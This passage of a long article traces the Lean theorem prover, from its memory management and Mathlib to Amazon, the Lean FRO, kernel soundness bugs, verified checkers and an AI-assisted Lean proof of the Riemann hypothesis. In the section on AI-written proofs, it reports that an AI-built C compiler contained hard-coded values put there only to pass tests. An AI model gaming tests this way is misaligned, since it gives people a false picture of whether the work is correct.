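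Ullrich and de Moura also reduced the amount of counting. A function that only inspects its argument can "borrow" the reference without changing the count. Updating a count that several threads might change at once requires slow, synchronised instructions, so the program uses them only for data it has passed to another thread. Reference counting normally cannot free data that refers back to itself, because its count never reaches zero, but Lean programs cannot create such data.

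When they switched off reuse, a test that inserts items into a search tree took 3.2 times as long, and one that simplifies formulas took 1.6 times as long. Several other tests didn't change. Treating all data as if threads shared it slowed the tests down even more on average. They also compared Lean with compilers for other functional languages (running times relative to Lean, lower is faster):

| Test | Lean 4 | Haskell (GHC) | OCaml | Standard ML (MLton) |
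|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating formulas | 1.00 | 2.23 | 1.51 | 0.98 |
| Simplifying constants in formulas | 1.00 | 2.73 | 5.11 | 1.15 |
| Sorting an array | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.37 | 0.54 |
| Inserting into a search tree | 1.00 | 2.44 | 1.03 | 3.25 |

The compilers differ in much more than memory management, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reference counting. Ullrich and de Moura also chose tests that resemble the work of compilers and proof assistants, where they expected reuse to help. The method loses its advantage when data is shared. When the tree test saved a copy of the tree after every insertion, Lean took 4.7 times as long as it did without the copies.

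De Moura developed the idea further with Alex Reinking, Ningning Xie and Daan Leijen for Koka, another functional language. With their algorithm, Perceus, a program keeps only data it can still use. The earlier method could hold memory for longer, and its peak memory use could grow without limit, according to a Utrecht thesis, *Reference Counting with Reuse in Roc*. The Perceus paper was a distinguished paper at PLDI 2021, a leading conference on programming languages.

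### Mathematicians adopt Lean

Avigad became Lean's first user a few months after the project began. He and de Moura had met in 2007, when de Moura gave a guest lecture on solvers at Carnegie Mellon. Thomas Hales, a mathematician who proved the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, attended every lecture of the 2015 course. In a talk at the Big Proof programme in Cambridge in June 2017, Hales announced that he would use Lean for his next project. Several people gathered around him afterwards to argue for other systems. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, watched the talk remotely.

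At the end of the programme, Lean's developers and users decided to move the mathematical library into its own repository, which became Mathlib. De Moura compared Lean to a cathedral, built to one design, and Mathlib to a bazaar, where many people contribute.

Buzzard began to use Lean for teaching and soon found that it required proof of even obvious facts. While preparing exercises for undergraduates, he had to prove that 2 is not equal to 1, as Science News recounts in *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*. In 2018 Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin set out to define perfectoid spaces, a recent and intricate idea in arithmetic geometry, in Lean. The work took months and many thousands of lines of code, but it showed other mathematicians that Lean could express the objects of current research.

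In November 2020 Peter Scholze, who had introduced perfectoid spaces, set users of proof assistants a harder test by challenging them to check one of his theorems, in what became the Liquid Tensor Experiment. He had spent much of 2019 "obsessed" with the proof and thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. Commelin led the team that took up the challenge in Lean. In May 2021 they finished the lemma that worried Scholze most, with only minor corrections, and in July 2022 they completed the whole theorem. Lean FRO's timeline dates the completion to July 2021, when only the lemma was done.

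Scholze wrote that he had "small lingering doubts" about the proof, although Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project* says he did not doubt it and only wanted to be sure. After the team corrected some constants, he described the mistake as exactly the kind of oversight he had feared. The team also simplified the proof. Commelin reported that he could see only about two steps ahead and relied on Lean to keep track of the rest.

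### The break with Lean 3

While Mathlib grew, de Moura and its users fell out. They reported problems faster than he could fix them, and Lean was a research project that Microsoft did not sell or support as a product. Some users threatened to "fork" Lean, which means copying its code and developing it separately. In a message at the time, de Moura called them "a bunch of entitled brats". In 2018 he made the Lean 4 repository private. He also stayed away from the first two Lean Together workshops, and he remembers the quiet as "amazing".

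This left Lean 3 users without the main developer of the system they worked with every day, and they had little say in Lean 4. Ebner and others kept developing Lean 3 as a "community version". Lean 4 would not run users' existing files, and many feared a repeat of Python 3, which was incompatible with earlier versions and split Python's users for years.

De Moura broke compatibility because he wanted to correct faults in Lean's syntax and in the meaning of some constructs, and keeping old files working would have preserved those faults. Mathlib also had only about 40,000 lines in 2018, few enough to rewrite from scratch if necessary. But Lean 4 took three years to write, and the community version of Lean was good enough for Mathlib to keep growing. Mathlib had more than a million lines by the time of the port.

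The two sides also needed each other. Microsoft's managers wanted evidence that Lean was useful, and Mathlib provided it. De Moura credits the library's success with bringing Lean more money and staff from 2021. He attended Lean Together in January 2021, when he and Ullrich presented Lean 4 publicly. In 2022 he reconciled with the community and arranged to hire Mathlib maintainers for the port to Lean 4.

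Mario Carneiro, with whom de Moura had often argued, worked with Selsam to write a translation program called Mathport. It converted ordinary definitions and proofs but not the users' own tactics, which came to more than 40,000 lines and had to be rewritten by hand. De Moura hired Carneiro and Kim Morrison for this work, and many volunteers helped. They finished in July 2023, a few months after de Moura had left Microsoft, and Lean 4.0 was officially released in September.

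Lean avoided a long split between versions like Python's because nearly all of its mathematics was in one library, whose maintainers moved it together. But the decision to break compatibility was based on an estimate of the work that was about 25 times too low, and volunteers did much of the extra work.

### Hartnett's history of Lean

The journalist Kevin Hartnett, who had reported on Lean since 2020, tells this story in *The Proof in the Code*, published in June 2026. In an interview with Publishers Weekly, Hartnett described de Moura as Lean's "dogged auteur", Avigad as an academic with a chief executive's gift for alliances, and Buzzard as an "uncensored showman". The reviewer for Science News found the book an inspiring story of collaboration, but thought its jumps in time and large cast could confuse readers.

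Hartnett attributes the spread of Lean among mathematicians to the persistence of a few people, chiefly Avigad, Buzzard, Commelin and Massot. He does so in *Quanta Books Releases The Proof in the Code*, an announcement by the Simons Foundation, his publisher's parent, which has also funded Lean's development. De Moura gave Gigante more technical reasons for Lean's success, saying that its developers listened to users, made it fast enough for large projects and let users extend it.

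Mathlib's contributors have written 50,000 lines of extensions, which supports de Moura's point about extending Lean. "Listening to users" fits the early years with Avigad and the period after 2021 better than the years of the private repository. Hartnett's explanation, unlike the technical one, accounts for why mathematicians put up with the work at all. A formal proof is 20 to 100 times as long as one on a blackboard, according to Breaking Math's article on its interview with Hartnett. In the early years, mathematicians also had little in the library to build on.

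### Honours

Lean received two major awards in 2025. One was the Skolem Award, which CADE gives to papers that have become among the most influential in the field. It went to the 2015 system description of Lean by de Moura, Kong, Avigad, van Doorn and von Raumer. De Moura had already won the award for a paper on E-matching.

Ebner, Kong, de Moura and Ullrich received the ACM SIGPLAN Programming Languages Software Award for Lean, ten years after Z3 won it. The committee praised Lean's "strong theoretical and engineering foundations" and its broad impact on industry and research. It also called Lean the "de facto choice" for AI systems that do mathematical reasoning.

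## Amazon, the Lean Focused Research Organization and AI-written proofs, since 2023

In 2023 de Moura left Microsoft for the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The group's founder, Byron Cook, says in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language* that AWS decided in 2014 to invest in automated reasoning for security. De Moura was a senior principal applied scientist until at least 1 August 2026. By 15 October he was signing his posts as a distinguished scientist, and that month the podcaster Ben Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, introduced him as a vice president as well.

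One of Amazon's uses of Lean is to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what with which data. A program called the policy engine reads the rules and decides whether to allow each request. An error in the engine could expose data even if customers wrote their rules carefully. A proof can show, for example, that the engine refuses every request that no rule permits. AWS released its Lean verification of Cedar in April 2024, according to the Lean FRO's timeline.

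Amazon has since used Lean for privacy software, for the compiler for its AI chips and for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. Its Bedrock AgentCore service lets customers limit what an agent may do, and Amazon uses Lean to prove that the language for writing those limits is correct. One Amazon scientist also used a language model with Lean to verify the repair protocol of the Aurora database. Cook and his colleague Shawn Bice say this took a fraction of the time manual work would have. When Computer Weekly asked for figures, de Moura gave none for Aurora.

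### The Lean FRO

Microsoft had never supported Lean as a product, and someone had to fix bugs, write documentation and make the system fast enough for a library as large as Mathlib. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization to do this work. Lean FRO (2023) announced the nonprofit on 25 July 2023, and it began operating in August. De Moura is its chief architect and Ullrich its head of engineering. By February 2026 the team had 20 people, as de Moura wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*

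A focused research organization (FRO) is a team that builds, as a public good, tools or infrastructure that a whole field of science needs. Convergent Research, which launches and runs such organizations, is the parent of the Lean FRO. The founders gave themselves five years, until 2028, to move Lean towards supporting itself.

Donors have paid for the work so far. The founding donors were the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, split equally between the FRO and Mathlib, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Harmonic, a company whose AI system Aristotle checks its answers with Lean, announced its gift in February 2026 in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean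 FRO*. Amazon donated that July, and Cook and Bice called its gift the largest single donation in the FRO's history. They didn't disclose the sum, but it must be more than the $5 million the FRO received from Gerko.

The FRO used to publish yearly plans. Its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 covers only six months, because, as the Lean FRO explains, the field is changing too quickly. The FRO has decided not to build a debugger for now, since AI agents are already good at isolating bugs. It also runs three AI projects:

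- In Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose the goals, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every contribution.
- In Hex, people write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write both the code and the proofs.
- Palomar is a public register of mathematical results that Lean has checked.

### The argument for AI-written proofs

In his February 2026 essay, de Moura argues that AI now writes code faster than people can review it. By then, Google and Microsoft had reported that AI generated 25 to 30% of their new code, and some programmers were accepting AI-written code without reading it. Even careful review misses errors. Reviewers missed Heartbleed for two years, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users.

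De Moura doesn't think more testing will solve the problem, because an AI system can fit its code to the tests. He cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, but de Moura says it also contained fixed values put there only to pass the tests. This wouldn't work with a proof, because a proof covers every input.

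Proving most software correct used to take too much work, and de Moura expects AI to change that. Recent work in mathematics partly supports this. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the gain because AI-written proofs can be wordy. One about sphere packing in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. In both cases the AI also had a known proof to follow, but new software has no such proof.

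If proofs become easy to produce, engineers will spend more of their time on specifications. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests that a programmer and an AI system write a slow program that is obviously correct, and that the AI then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result.

He also argues that the tool that checks the proofs should have a small kernel and show the AI what remains to be proved after each step. He writes that solvers that only answer yes or no give the AI nothing to learn from, and that their proofs break after small edits. He had seen the same brittleness in Z3. Above all, he argues, the checker must be open source and no single vendor should control it, because a company that sold both the AI and the checker would have a conflict of interest.

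Amazon's role is in tension with that last condition, because the company employs the FRO's chief architect, made the largest gift and sells AI services that rely on Lean. De Moura told Computer Weekly that an independent nonprofit keeps Lean's community growing, and Cook said that open development lets users and auditors inspect the tools. Anyone can also write a checker for Lean proofs without permission from Amazon or the FRO, which is a stronger safeguard.

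### The zlib experiment

De Moura's main evidence about software was an experiment by Kim Morrison at the FRO. Morrison had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved this theorem for all data under one gigabyte and every compression level:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

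Claude needed some bound to complete the proof and chose a size limit that worked, though the limit has nothing to do with zlib. De Moura expects such leftovers to disappear as the tools improve.

The theorem rules out data loss, but two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The tests were still needed as evidence that the Lean version follows the zlib format and makes files smaller.

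In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan searched the new library for bugs using an AI agent, also Claude, and described the search in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on the blog kirancodes. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the library's own code in more than 105 million runs.

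It did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the library's ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The reader used a size written in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A very large number there could wrap round to a small one, as in the Windows 7 bug that Z3 had helped find.

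The proof was sound, although the title of Gopinathan's post suggests otherwise. Users of the library would still have been exposed to the bugs, because they run the whole program, not just the verified part.

### Objections about specifications

When programmers discussed de Moura's essay on the forum Lobsters, one commenter objected to his claim that if each component carries a proof against a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction". Verified parts can each meet their own specifications and together still break a rule for the whole system.

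Suppose one controller turns on the heating below 20 degrees and another opens the windows above 19. Both can be verified, yet at 19.5 degrees the heating runs with the windows open. Another commenter thought that by "shared specification" de Moura might mean one that covers the whole system. The claim would then be correct, but someone would still have to specify that the heating must be off when a window is open, and prove that the controllers together obey this rule. De Moura doesn't mention that work in his next sentence, which says that you can "verify each piece independently and know the whole is sound".

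A commenter who had read AI-generated specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems, said that people using them often proved theorems that had little to do with the behaviour they needed. For example, a specification might define a payment as valid if the customer or the bank approved it, and the AI might then prove that a payment approved by neither is not valid. The theorem is true, but it only repeats the definition and doesn't show that the program blocks such payments. According to the commenter, the only people who avoided this problem already knew how to write TLA+.

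De Moura partly anticipates this objection in his essay. He accepts that proof cannot settle what "correct" should mean, but argues that a public, formal specification at least lets people inspect the choice. He also suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language, but readers would then have to trust the AI's explanation. Having people write the specifications themselves, as in Hex, is a better answer, though it requires people skilled enough to write them.

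The same gap exists in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" under an external force, and published a Lean version with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also proved that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Even so, if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a valid Lean proof establishes it whether or not the written proof is right.

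### False proofs in Lean

All of this assumes that the checker works. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false statement as proved. One such bug is enough to "prove" anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In his March 2026 post *Who Watches the Provers?*, de Moura had pointed to external checkers as a protection. Lean can export a proof as data, which a separately written program can then check again.

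In July people using AI found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the FRO released a fix on 22 July. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only from a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways of cheating already existed. It didn't affect people who used Comparator, the FRO's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

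A bug that came to light three days later did affect them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey had written in Rust. On 28 July Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The FRO had a fix within an hour.

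de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated bugs were involved. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda checked that part but had a flaw elsewhere, which Bailey's project had fixed only a week before the report, and Kumar's proof passed through both gaps. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

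De Moura called the kernel bug a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean files could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean rejects the faulty definition. A program had to send the definition straight to the kernel, so some users proposed restricting such programs. De Moura refused, since an attacker could also alter Lean's files or memory directly, and the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

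He also concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs. Two programs are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but an attacker can look for a bug in each checker and combine them. The checkers are also not all independent. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of its design.

Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, was more critical in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car that breaks down when the first one does. In his view, too much is built into Lean's kernel. Isabelle constructs complicated types from a few basic principles. This tedious work happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot produce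 a contradiction.

De Moura's postmortem, two days later, gave a counterexample of sorts. Daniel Selsam, who had worked on Lean 3 and was by then at OpenAI, had used a cybersecurity AI system to find more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's criticism of the kernel's size has held up better. The FRO has since begun to simplify the logic the kernel implements, and Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels.

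### Verified checkers

The FRO fixed the bugs, added internal checks to the kernel and supported new external checkers. But any new checker could contain mistakes too, so Joachim Breitner, who works at the FRO, wanted one with a proof that it would never accept a false statement.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a first attempt that began on 30 July. It interpreted every Lean type as a set and every term as a member of the set for its type. The checker also had to prove that each step it took was correct under this interpretation. The method handled a good part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow.

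His next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof about the checking program itself, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory. A proof of a contradiction would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept one. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel.

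The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof correctly. Lean's compiler could also introduce an error when compiling con-leche. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

Since version 4.35.0, from October 2026, Lean has included these checkers, and a single command runs them all:

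| Checker | Written by | Language | Proof about the checker itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | C++ | None |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Rust | None |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Lean | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Lean | Accepts no contradiction, if set theory is consistent |
| con-ron | AI, supervised by Breitner | Rust | Follows con-leche's algorithm |

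Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. De Moura was more immediately worried about the size of Lean projects. One already had more than 50 million lines, and users were proposing libraries of a billion lines, which external checkers could not yet handle.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to find. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines.

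Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained how to judge such claims. OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had systematically tested what that code proved. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof by the four criteria from that post:

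1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined the wording.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The library proves that statement and not a similar one. Comparator and con-leche each compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
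4. The proof is valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people accepted it. They worked from the exported data, so malicious code in the library could not have interfered.

Most of the checks took hours. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files had compiled by the afternoon of the announcement. Nanoda accepted the full proof that evening after less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption.

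Anthropic's Claude contributed to the proof, wrote con-leche and helped Sutherland run the checks. De Moura had argued that the checker should be separate from the AI that produces the work. Here that separation depended on the official kernel, nanoda and the other checkers that Claude had not written.

The proof was also an easier case than most software because mathematicians had long agreed on the statement, which was already in Mathlib. For a new program, somebody first has to write the specification and decide whether it is right. Checking the proof did not show why the hypothesis is true, and the communities looked to mathematicians to extract the new ideas from the 17 million lines.
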